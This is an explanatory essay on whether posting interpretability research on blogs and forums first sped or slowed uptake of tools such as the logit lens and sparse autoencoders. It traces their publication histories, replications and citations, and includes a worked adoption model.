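# Did publishing on blogs first speed or slow the uptake of interpretability tools?

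## What blog-first publication is and how uptake can be judged

Blog-first publication means posting a research result on the web before, or instead of, releasing it as a preprint or peer-reviewed paper. It has been common in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report that until mid-2023 most work by its safety-minded researchers appeared only on blogs, forums and chat servers. Web posts first described or popularised several tools now standard in the field, including the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors.

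A blog post is quick to publish and anyone can read it. But it gets little checking first, and readers of AI safety forums are only a small share of a tool's potential users. So it is not obvious whether posting first led people to adopt these tools sooner or later than the ordinary academic route would have.

### What the tools do

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that consist of a stack of layers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists up through the stack. The numbers it computes on the way are its activations. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to it:

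*list after the layer = list before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output*

Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their long survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream at any point as the token's starting list plus everything the layers have added so far, apart from some rescaling. In a twelve-layer model, the final stream is therefore a sum of 25 terms (the starting list and two outputs per layer), and a researcher can ask what any one of them contributed to the prediction.

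An interpretability tool is a reusable method or program for reading or changing these numbers. The logit lens reads them by applying the model's final step to the stream at a middle layer, which shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, traces the method to the additive structure of the stream. A steering vector changes the numbers. The researcher adds a chosen direction, multiplied by some strength, to the activations and watches how the output shifts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name.

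Interpretability tools rely on ordinary software. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a library that lets researchers save, alter, delete or replace activations while a model such as GPT-2 runs. With such a library installed, a person can try the simpler tools in an afternoon, which is partly why a blog post can be enough to pass a tool on.

### Four routes to publication

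The quickest route is a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked sites that share a codebase and a database (together, "the forums"). The Alignment Forum is more selective. According to its 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, 50 to 100 members could post there without review and could promote other people's posts. Everyone else waits up to three days for a decision. Meanwhile, the post is up on LessWrong, where readers can comment on it, as the forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* explains. The FAQ presents this arrangement as better than journals because it offers immediate publication, easy linking and "distributed rating of quality". In practice the rating is mostly votes, which readers can cast without rerunning an experiment.

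Laboratories can also publish on their own websites. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site that carries both long, finished articles and short notes. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined how much a model's internal features overlap between English and French versions of the same text. Their note appeared under a request to treat such results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper". The same request appeared above Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, so the format is still in use. Articles hosted by a laboratory carry its name, but they count as blog-first publication just as forum posts do.

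A preprint is a complete paper that its authors release before peer review, or without it. Computer scientists usually post theirs on arXiv, where volunteer moderators check each submission for subject and scholarly interest but do not test whether the results hold. *Volunteer Moderators*, a page on arXiv's site, describes these as quick checks and says the vast majority of submissions meet the requirements. The Decoder reports that arXiv has become stricter about review articles and position papers in computer science and now relies on outside peer review to filter them. This change does not affect ordinary research papers.

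For a peer-reviewed paper, a conference or journal sends the work to referees, who can demand more experiments or reject it. Review usually takes months. This is the only one of the four routes that requires outsiders to read the work critically before publication, although referees seldom rerun the code.

Barez and colleagues colour their citations by whether the source was peer reviewed, so preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts all share one colour. They warn readers not to take that colour as a sign of lower quality. Under this scheme, a preprint has no better standing than a forum post. A preprint mostly gains an academic form and, with it, academic readers.

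Here, "paper" includes both preprints and peer-reviewed papers. A post-then-paper result is one that its authors post on a blog first and later write up as a paper. A post-only result never gets a paper from its original authors. The head start is the time between a tool's first post and its first paper, so a post-only tool has no head start to measure.

### Signs of uptake

Uptake is the use of a tool by people other than its authors. It can be judged by replications, extensions, software use and citations, but each is an incomplete measure.

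Replication, in which someone else reruns the method and checks the result, is the most direct sign of uptake. But most users apply a tool to their own problem without replicating anything. People may also not report failed replications, in which case counting the published ones makes a tool look more reliable than it is.

Extensions are new variants of a tool, or applications of it to a new kind of model. They take real work, so they are decent evidence of interest. But counting them understates interest in tools that already work well, and it partly measures a tool's defects, since people create some variants to fix them.

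Software use can be tracked through downloads and through code that imports a package. One library usually bundles many tools, so a download does not show which of them the user wanted, and automated systems download packages too. People can also write their own version of a method as short as the logit lens and leave no record.

Citations are the easiest measure of uptake to count and probably the worst guide to it alone. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) reports that around half of the citations in the Web of Science, a large index of academic literature, only mention earlier work as background. Valenzuela and Etzioni built a classifier to identify citations that use or extend the cited work, and found that about 15% did. *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024), which recounts their result, found somewhat lower proportions in its own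 computer science sample.

Citation counts can also understate uptake. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023) found that, for influential discoveries, mentions by name without any reference outnumber formal citations. The gap is probably wider for a tool with a catchy name and no paper to cite. Citations can also credit the wrong work. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a popular guide attributed activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another) to a 2022 paper, although two groups had already used it on neural networks in 2020.

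The four signs also appear at different speeds. A reader can post a replication in the comments within days, but a citation appears only after someone has written and released another paper. Anyone who dates uptake by citations alone will therefore tend to miss what happened during a short head start.

### The counterfactual question

The effect of publishing on a blog first depends on when people would have adopted the same tool if it had first appeared as a paper, which nobody can observe. Suppose a tool appears as a post in January and as a paper in October, and outsiders start using it in March. The post brought adoption forward by seven months only if the paper would still have come out in October without it. The authors might have finished the paper by April if they had not spent weeks writing the post and answering comments, in which case seven months overstates the gain. Or they might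 never have finished it without a commenter who talked them into extra experiments, in which case seven months understates the gain.

For results published only as posts, the realistic alternative was often not publishing at all. Anthropic's team, for example, says in its updates that it is unlikely ever to write a paper about some of the points it shares there. In such cases, even a few users are a gain. Other authors may have had enough material for a paper but stopped at the post because it felt like the end of the project. If so, the post kept the tool from reaching most of its possible readers.

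People who favour early posting expect it to give a head start, bring in feedback while the work can still change, and put code into other people's hands. If they are right, we should see outsiders using and extending a tool before its paper exists, and some of the paper's improvements should trace back to comments on the post. Critics argue that posts are thinly validated, reach the wrong readers and earn their authors little credit. If they are right, we should see use stay within the forums until the paper appears and then jump, academics reinvent the tool or cite someone else's later version, and serious faults come to light only after other people have built on it.

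Publishing on a blog first could speed a tool's uptake among forum readers and slow it among everyone else. The answer would then depend on whose uptake one cares about.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a post reaches 100 people, and 10% of them adopt the tool. A paper nine months later reaches 1,000 people, and 3% of them adopt it. For simplicity, adopters start using the tool on the day of publication and never stop, the two audiences do not overlap, and the paper would have appeared in month nine even without the post. An adopter-month is one person using the tool for one month.

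| Route | Adopters before month 9 | Adopters from month 9 | Adopter-months by month 12 | Adopter-months by month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-only | 10 | 10 | 120 | 240 |
| Paper-only | 0 | 30 | 90 | 450 |
| Post-then-paper | 10 | 40 | 210 | 690 |

Whether post-only or paper-only publication ranks higher depends on when uptake is measured. The paper has more adopters on the day it comes out, but the post has more total adopter-months until halfway through the fourteenth month. Word of mouth could keep the post ahead for longer. If each of the ten early adopters had brought in two colleagues by month nine, post-only would reach 540 adopter-months by month 24, compared with 450 for the paper.

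In the example, publishing a post and then a paper comes out ahead of the other two routes at every date. This result is almost inevitable because the example gives that route all the advantages of the other two. It assumes that the post does not harm the paper, which may not be true.

If the ten early adopters would have picked up the tool from the paper anyway, both routes end with 30 people. The post then adds 90 adopter-months (ten people times nine months). Thirty people accumulate that many in three months, so publishing only the paper yields more adopter-months if work on the post delayed the paper by more than three months.

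The post might also lower the chance that a paper ever appears. If the audiences are again separate, the post guarantees 240 adopter-months by month 24, and the paper adds 450 if it appears. Going straight to a paper guarantees 450, so posting first yields less on average if the chance of a follow-up paper falls below about 47%. If the paper does appear but people treat it as old news, posting first yields less only if the paper wins fewer than 14 adopters, rather than 30.

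In these calculations, all use counts as a benefit. But if the tool has a fault that a referee would have caught, people may have to throw away the results they produced during the 90 adopter-months before the paper.

### Confounders

Several things besides the publication route affect how fast a tool spreads, including the author's fame. A well-known researcher gets readers in any format and also loses less by skipping the paper, so posts by famous people will make posting look more effective than it is.

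A laboratory's backing can also increase uptake, sometimes by a lot. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, work from Anthropic often becomes a focus for the whole community, and its 2023 web article on sparse autoencoders prompted a flurry of follow-up work. They list eleven examples, all from 2024. It would be strange to give the web format much of the credit, since the article also had a leading laboratory's name, staff and computing power behind it.

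The effect of a tool's simplicity is harder to separate from the effect of publishing on a blog first. A simple tool fits in a post and is also easy to adopt, so tools that began as posts may have spread quickly because they were simple. A fair comparison would need a paper-first tool that is about as simple.

The field's growth biases the comparison the other way, in favour of papers. New researchers have kept arriving, many of them through MATS, a training program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. A paper that follows a blog post therefore reaches a larger field. If the field doubled every year, for example, a paper published nine months after the post would have about 70% more potential users, and part of any jump in uptake after the paper would have happened without it.

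## Case history: the logit lens

In August 2020, the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist described the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, a forum post. Nostalgebraist did not follow it with a paper, so the tool is post-only. The post carried no laboratory's name, which removes laboratory reputation as a confounder. The tool's simplicity is still a confounder, since few interpretability tools are easier to run.

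### How the method works

GPT-2, the OpenAI model that nostalgebraist studied, normally makes its prediction once, after the last layer. It rescales the final residual stream to a standard size (normalisation) and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, three tokens with logits of 3, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%.

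The logit lens performs this final step early. To read layer *l*, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on a text and save the residual stream after layer *l*, at the position of interest.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to it.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix to get a logit for every token.
4. Apply softmax to get probabilities.
5. Read off the tokens with the highest probabilities.

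In symbols:

*pₗ = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))*

Here *hₗ* is the stream after layer *l*, *W* is the output matrix and *pₗ* is the list of probabilities. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual prediction. In the largest GPT-2, *hₗ* is a list of 1,600 numbers and *W* has 50,257 rows. The model has 48 layers, so the lens gives 48 successive guesses for each position, without any training.

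One of the post's plots shows GPT-2 processing the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess at some of the earlier layers is "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor"). At later layers it is "oregressive", which matches the abstract's "autoregressive". A few tokens later, after "model with 175", the top guess changes from "million" to a comma, although the abstract has "billion". The lens therefore tracks the model's final prediction, whether or not it is correct.

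It is not obvious that the logit lens should work. As nostalgebraist points out, one could build a model with the same outputs as GPT-2 in which every layer first rotates the list of numbers arbitrarily. The middle layers would hold the same information, but the output matrix would turn it into nonsense. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 is not like this. Each layer adds to the stream, so leaving most of it unchanged is the easiest option. And developers usually train transformers with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons make it likely, but not certain, that the layers share a coordinate system. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* lists this assumption as the method's main limitation.

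### What the post contained

The post came with a Colab notebook, a page of code that anyone can run in a web browser. A reader could paste in a different text and get the same kinds of plots within minutes.

The plots compared the layers in three ways. They showed each layer's top guess, how highly each layer ranked the model's final output token, and how far each layer's probability distribution was from the final one, using a measure of difference called KL divergence. From these plots, nostalgebraist described a typical progression from nonsense in some very early layers, through shallow guesses of the right part of speech, to better guesses that the later layers refine.

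The evidence in the original post came from a handful of texts. The main plots cover 20 consecutive tokens from a single abstract. Other examples include a sentence that repeats the word "plasma" and a passage that loops. The post included no averages over a large sample and no results from other model families, and a referee would probably have asked for both.

The post's claims were fairly modest, though. It calls the method a "lens" because it extracts only some of the information in the activations, and the rest may not show up as predicted tokens at all. Its boldest claim was that the input disappears almost at once, since after the first layer the stream already looked more like the final output than like the input token. This puzzled nostalgebraist, who had expected a gradual shift and wondered whether "some math fact" would explain it.

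### What readers changed

Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, helped with that puzzle by suggesting that each layer be compared with the input instead of the final output. KL divergence is not a true distance, so comparing every layer with the final output can misleadingly suggest a sudden jump. The notebook could already make the new comparison, and nostalgebraist added a long section with the plots. The jump was still there but much smaller. Input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of roughly 50,000, and the first "plasma" in the repeated sentence was very well preserved, presumably so that later layers could copy it. According to nostalgebraist, this "arguably resolves" some of the original confusion.

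The comments improved the post's interpretation of its results but didn't change the method. Another reader thought nostalgebraist had made a mistake about GPT-2's output matrix. The post describes it as the input matrix used in reverse, but the reader had found two separate matrices in a popular software library. In reply, nostalgebraist cited the relevant lines of OpenAI's own code and the equations in the original GPT paper, and the reader accepted this. A referee's query would have led to much the same exchange in private.

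Other suggestions had no visible follow-up. One commenter proposed training a simple linear model to reconstruct the input from each layer, which would have directly tested how much of the input survives. nostalgebraist called it a great idea, but nobody reported a result in the comments. Nobody there asked for averages over many texts either.

In a second notebook, released in May 2021, nostalgebraist tried the lens on models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo and CTRL, and looked separately at what the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer contributed. The notebook also included a variant of the final step that helped a great deal with some models. The plain version failed on GPT-Neo. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which introduced a trained version of the lens, later reported this failure to academic readers.

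One reader wrote, "I think there's a paper in here". By the middle of 2021, nostalgebraist had a second notebook covering several models, and arguably had most of the material for a paper.

### Early uptake

LessWrong lists the pages that link to each post. On 8 August 2026, the list for the logit lens post contained 63 forum posts, not counting comments and a copy of one post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

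| Year | Forum posts that link to the original post |
|---|---|
| 2020 (from August) | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 |
| 2022 | 10 |
| 2023 | 16 |
| 2024 | 13 |
| 2025 | 13 |
| 2026 (to 8 August) | 8 |

The list may be incomplete, because it contains nothing with a score below one point. A link is also weak evidence of use. Two of the 63 are editions of the same annotated reading list, and some of the others may be by nostalgebraist. On the other hand, people tend to stop linking to a method once its name is well known, which may partly explain why the numbers level off after 2023.

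Even so, uptake was clearly slow at first. Only three forum posts linked to the logit lens in its first 16 months, although forum readers were the easiest for it to reach. Ten posts linked to it in 2022, all before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, so the rise came before the general rush of interest in language models. Growth in the field is a more likely cause; one of the ten posts, for example, is an application to the MATS training program.

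At least one person outside the forums took up the method more quickly. J Alammar, who was already writing illustrated explanations of transformers, published a web article, *Finding the Words to Say* (2021), that urged readers to read the original post. With it, Alammar released software for making similar plots, as part of an open-source library for inspecting language models called Ecco. Alammar then described the library in *Ecco* (2021), a paper at the August meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language processing. This was apparently the first academic paper to cite the post, and Ecco the first outside software to include the method.

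Alammar also found a new use for the lens. One test compared how each layer of DistilGPT-2, a small six-layer model, ranked "is" and "are" after the words "The keys to the cabinet". The first five layers ranked "is" higher. Only the last ranked "are" higher, which raises the question of where in the model the grammar gets worked out.

An outsider had therefore built on the tool and got the result through peer review about a year after the post. If nostalgebraist had started a conference paper in August 2020 instead, it might well have appeared at the same meeting, before Ecco's version had been written. In this case the post probably sped up adoption by several months. The gain is smaller if the alternative was a quick preprint, which nostalgebraist could have released by the end of 2020, but it is far from certain that Alammar would have noticed a preprint by an unknown author.

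Academic work on the lens itself picked up later. The tuned lens paper appeared in March 2023. Two months later, *VISIT* (2023) used the logit lens to follow how information moves through a model and mentioned two "very recent" attempts to improve the lens. *Backward Lens* (2024) applied the same projection to gradients, which determine how a model's weights change during training, and noted growing interest in the approach. Uptake therefore began in 2021 but was limited until 2022 on the forums and about 2023 in academic papers.

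In 2020, there were few language models to apply the logit lens to. The method needs access to a model's activations, and as one commenter noted of a related idea, only OpenAI had that for GPT-3. When a good open model arrived, people applied the lens quickly. A forum post on decoding the middle layers of Llama 2 went up on 21 July 2023, three days after Meta released the model. A paper in 2020 would have faced the same shortage of models, so much of the slow start probably had little to do with where the method first appeared.

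### Credit for a pseudonymous author

Most papers cite the pseudonym "nostalgebraist" as they would a surname. The reference list of *From Stories to Features* (2026) gives nostalgebraist as the author and LessWrong as the publisher, in the same format as the conference papers it cites. *LoRA-Drop* (2026), which is about making language models run more efficiently, also gives the month of the post and the date it was accessed. *Backward Lens* even says that nostalgebraist "discovered" the method.

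Texts that cite the post sometimes omit its author's name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the logit lens under its own heading, with formulas, but credits it in a footnote only to "the following blog post", with a link. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, a chapter of teaching material, call the source "an anonymous blog post". This is not quite right, because the author used a consistent pseudonym, which lets readers connect one piece of work to the next. The slip is understandable, but students who learn the method from that page will not learn who came up with it.

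These lapses look like exceptions. The bigger drawback for the author is probably that the citations are not attached to a legal name. A researcher who needed a job or a grant could not easily point to them without giving up the pseudonym. Someone who chooses a pseudonym may not mind this, so the case is weak evidence about how much publishing on a blog first hurts people who depend on academic credit.

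Nostalgebraist has also, arguably, received too much credit. The post presents its observation as one the author had "not seen made elsewhere". But a commenter later found *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, a paper from a few months earlier about BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. According to the commenter, the paper used "essentially the same technique", and they asked people to cite both. Alammar's web article also mentions earlier work by Voita and colleagues that followed hidden states from layer to layer. Yet the name "logit lens" stuck, and *VISIT*, *Backward Lens* and many others name nostalgebraist when they introduce the method.

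Two versions of nearly the same idea came out in the same year, one as a paper and one as a post, and the post became the standard reference. This counts against the view that a paper is the surer way to get a tool adopted, but the comparison is loose. The BERT paper's title also mentions improving BERT, so the paper may not have been meant to offer a general tool for looking inside models. The post had a memorable name, readable plots and code that ran in a browser, and it was about GPT, the kind of model that most researchers would soon be studying. Any of these could matter more than the format. A paper could have had all of them too, so the comparison shows at most that academic form was neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption.

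### Uses and descendants up to 2026

Six years on, the logit lens is still in everyday use. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* calls it the most prominent technique for translating a model's internal states into words. Researchers now mostly use it alongside other tools to find where in a model something happens.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), for example, studies why language models miscount the letters in a word. It reads the stream twice in every layer, before the attention part and before the feed-forward part, to find where the model suppresses the right answer. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) examines whether models can tell that a researcher has tampered with their activations. It applies the lens from the layer of the tampering onwards and tracks the probabilities of "yes" and "no", adding up variants with capital letters or a leading space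 and, for the Chinese-developed model Qwen, the Chinese equivalents. The paper uses its own implementation, built from the model's published weights, so download counts would not include it.

People outside large institutions use the logit lens too. In *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (2025), Kongmanee, an independent researcher in Toronto, gave GPT-2 questions along with several documents, one of which contained the answer. Kongmanee recorded the layer at which the correct token first became the top guess and the layer from which it stayed the top guess. The gap between the two was widest, on average, when the answer was in a middle document. The preprint is short and preliminary, but a free tool that doesn't have to be trained makes this sort of project possible.

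*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the logit lens for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10. It also repeats nostalgebraist's original caveat from 2020, that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

The exact method has been passed on less accurately. According to the post, its plots use activations after normalisation but without the learned rescaling that normally follows. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), a study of a multilingual model, cites nostalgebraist for using the stream *before* normalisation, and its formula has no normalisation step. This may only be loose wording, but the difference could matter because the study applies a probability threshold of 0.1, and dividing the whole stream by a single number changes the probabilities even when it leaves the token order unchanged. The post gave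 this detail in a brief note for experts and did not write the method out as one formula. A methods section might have prevented the confusion. Readers should have been able to settle such questions by checking the notebook, but a commenter reported that changes in a software library it depended on had started to affect it.

The lens has also inspired other tools. Besides the tuned lens, Goswami and Bompilwar describe three that began as academic work by other people. Future Lens looks for tokens further ahead, Patchscopes uses a language model to put an internal state into words, and Diffusion Lens does something similar for the part of an image generator that reads text.

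The most prominent recent descendant comes from Anthropic. On 6 July 2026, the company announced its "J-space" research in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The full article, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and describes it as "a principled refinement of the logit lens". The connection is easy to see in the formula:

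*pₗ = softmax(W · norm(Jₗ · hₗ))*

The only new element is the matrix *Jₗ*. To compute it, the researchers measure how a small change to the stream at layer *l* would alter the final stream at the same position and at later ones, then average the result over a thousand prompts. The matrix represents the typical effect of all the remaining layers. Replacing it with the identity matrix, which leaves the stream unchanged, gives nostalgebraist's formula.

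The extra matrix addresses the coordinate problem that the post had illustrated with rotating layers. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma, an open 34-layer model from Google, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" became visible only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layer 22 to layer 24. The comparison covers only one prompt, and the tools measure slightly different things. The logit lens estimates the next token, whereas the J-lens picks up words that the model is disposed to produce now or later.

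On a similar prompt about the number of legs, Anthropic's researchers also replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its answer changed from 8 to 6. Unlike a list of top tokens, this result is evidence that the model was using the concept.

Anthropic first published the J-lens on its own website, as a refinement of the logit lens, which had appeared only as a blog post. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the J-lens that also cites nostalgebraist's post, came out in August, within two months of the announcement. The logit lens was apparently first cited in a paper about a year after it was published, but it did not have Anthropic's name behind it, and the field was smaller then.

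## Case history: sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are probably the best-documented case in interpretability of a method that was posted online before it appeared in a paper. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an article from Anthropic, described an obstacle to reading neural networks. Three months later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, posted a simple way around it on the forums in a report of unfinished work, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022).

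The first paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023), came from a mostly different group. Within five weeks, Anthropic published its own results in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 September 2022 | Anthropic publishes its article on superposition |
| 12–18 December 2022 | Conjecture's interim report appears |
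| 30 April 2023 | The same authors post a small update |
| 2 June 2023 | Outside researchers post a replication on artificial data, with code |
| 16 June 2023 | A replication on small transformers and an explainer appear |
| July 2023 | Posts report features in a small language model and automated scores for them |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues release their preprint |
| 4 October 2023 | Anthropic publishes *Towards Monosemanticity* |
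| 2024 | The Cunningham paper appears at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference |

The head start was therefore about nine months. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a web article, is a blog-first publication too, although it reads like a paper.

### Superposition and the method

Many neurons in a model respond to several unrelated things, which makes the model harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues describe a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features (roughly, concepts) than it has neurons, and that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations rather than its own neuron.

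Three features can share two numbers in this way if they are represented as three arrows on a flat page, spaced 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, the activations lie along its arrow, and anyone who knows the arrows can tell which feature it is. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel out and no feature appears to be active. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once, a property called sparsity.

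An SAE tries to find the arrows from the activations alone. Its encoder turns a list of activations, *x*, into a longer list, *f*, with one number for each feature it has learned:

*f = ReLU(E · x + b)*

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original list:

*x̂ = D · f*

Here *E* and *D* are matrices, *b* is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and the full set of columns is the "dictionary". Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

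*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)*

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by *α*. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the activations are (1, 1). The SAE can rebuild them by using the first two features at strength 1, for a total of 2, or by using only the third at a strength of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a smaller penalty. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the columns of *D* must keep a length of one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty just by making its directions longer.

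The components of the method already existed. Neuroscientists had used sparse coding to study the visual cortex since the 1990s, and Yun and colleagues had applied a related method to a transformer in 2021. The Conjecture team showed that a very simple version might be enough to recover features from superposition.

### The interim report

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has found them. The Conjecture team avoided this problem by using artificial "toy" data whose features they knew. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as features, made each data point by adding up about five of them at random strengths, and gave the SAE only these sums. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to appear together.

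The team measured success by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. For each true feature, the team found the most similar direction in the dictionary and then averaged these best scores:

*MMCS = average over true features g of [ maxⱼ cos(dⱼ, g) ]*

If an SAE matched one true feature with a similarity of 0.98 and another only with 0.60, for instance, its MMCS would be 0.79.

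On the toy data, SAEs recovered the true features almost completely for values of *α* from about 0.03 to 0.3 and for dictionaries one to eight times as large as the number of true features. Sharkey and his co-authors had been unsure this would work, because they thought an SAE might rebuild the data well using the wrong directions. Other researchers they had asked were unsure too.

The team then trained SAEs on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. The model's true features were unknown, so the team relied on three indirect signs that had worked on the toy data. They checked whether some dictionary entries never activated (which suggests that the dictionary is too large), whether the loss stayed flat over a range of *α*, and whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same directions.

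The results were weak. Similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, and the loss was inconclusive. Even the largest dictionary, with 102,400 entries, had no inactive entries. Taken at face value, this meant that a model with a residual stream of 256 numbers had more than 100,000 features, and that SAEs for large models might cost more to train than the models themselves. The figure came with many warnings, but Sharkey later regretted publishing it because many readers took it too seriously.

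A referee would probably have asked for more work on the language model half. The researchers could have waited until they had fixed it, but they explained that they posted when they did to let other people start using the method and to get early feedback. They left out the code to save time.

### What the comments caught

Some of the feedback was good. After a discussion with colleagues, one commenter argued that the toy data had too few features per dimension for the features to interfere much with each other. Sharkey accepted that this probably explained a lot of the mismatch with the real model. The report had already listed limited superposition as one of seven possible causes, but the comment seems to have made Sharkey take it more seriously.

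Another exchange counts more against the view that comments can replace review. A reader noticed that larger dictionaries needed larger values of *α*, and reasoned that the code either had a bug or divided the penalty by the size of the dictionary. The code did divide the penalty, and Sharkey added the missing term to the text and defended the choice as practical. About a year later, in a retrospective under Conjecture's report, Sharkey called the choice "pretty silly". Dividing the penalty had made good settings harder to find, and Sharkey recalled that Logan Smith, a co-author of the Cunningham paper, had worked this out while using the method. The reader had spotted the oddity quickly, but it took someone building on the work to establish that it was a mistake.

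The update in April 2023 was a set of ten slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, who had done most of the work in January and February. The toy data now had eight features per dimension instead of two. The language model had a residual stream of only 16 numbers, and the SAEs read a layer of 64 neurons. This time, the plots for the toy data and the model looked much more alike. The three researchers suspected that they had not trained their earlier SAEs for long enough.

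They very tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, about 600 of them easy to label. A random sample included Greek letters, units of time or distance, and the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". It also included several features that they marked as polysemantic, which is the problem SAEs are meant to remove. The evidence was better than in December but still thin, and they said they had not had much time for the project.

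### The replications of June 2023

On 2 June, outside researchers posted a replication of the toy results. They said the original code was proprietary, so they were releasing their own for others to test and extend. They also mentioned two more replications, one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and one by Adam Shai. At least three parties had therefore reproduced the central result within six months, although the original code was not public.

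Most papers get much less checking than this, but the lack of code probably slowed uptake. Anyone could run the logit lens in a browser on the day it came out, whereas a reader who wanted to try an SAE in early 2023 first had to write one and then find workable settings, working from a description that included a misleading penalty term.

The pages that link to the interim report are consistent with this. By April 2024, 24 forum posts had linked to it, not counting comments and copies on the Effective Altruism Forum. Only two of these were research posts from the first five and a half months, and one was an update from the report's own team. Nine more research posts appeared between June and September 2023. Open code is unlikely to be the only reason for the increase, because the replicators were also preparing for a round of the MATS program, which would have brought new people to the topic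 in June even without the code.

An explainer published on 16 June restated the report in terms of linear algebra and showed that sparsity is essential, because without it no method can recover 512 unknown strengths from 256 numbers. It also disputed the report's reading of one plot. The report had said that agreement between dictionaries should peak at the correct size, but according to the explainer, the plot seemed to peak at half that size, perhaps because SAEs learn the most common features first. A careful referee might have raised the same objection six months earlier, though probably not in public.

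### What the paper added

Sharkey, who had moved to Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, supervised the Cunningham project and is listed last of the paper's five authors. The others are Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs Smith and Robert Huben; Braun and Millidge are not included. Bricken and colleagues name three of these four as having replicated or extended the interim report in their own posts. The paper therefore came mostly from early users of the post, working under one of its original authors.

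Cunningham and colleagues also took all the next steps that Sharkey and colleagues had listed on the last slide of the April update. They tried larger models, showed that SAE features were easier to interpret than neurons or random directions, automated the labelling and edited a model through its features.

They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two public language models, and mostly read the residual stream instead of the neurons. To score a feature, they used a procedure from OpenAI:

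1. Give GPT-4 several passages on which the feature is strongly active and ask it to describe what the feature responds to.
2. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and have it predict how active the feature will be on each token of some other passages.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the real activity.

A score of 1 means the description predicts the feature perfectly. Scores varied a lot between features, and the first five in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. On average, SAE features scored far higher in the early layers than neurons, random directions or two older statistical methods, but this advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one.

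In a second test, the researchers checked whether the features affected the model's output. When a story about two people ends with "Alice gave a snack to", the model should name the other person. The researchers changed that person's name, then copied feature values from the run with the new name into the original run until the model's output shifted to match. This took fewer changes with SAE features than with directions from principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data.

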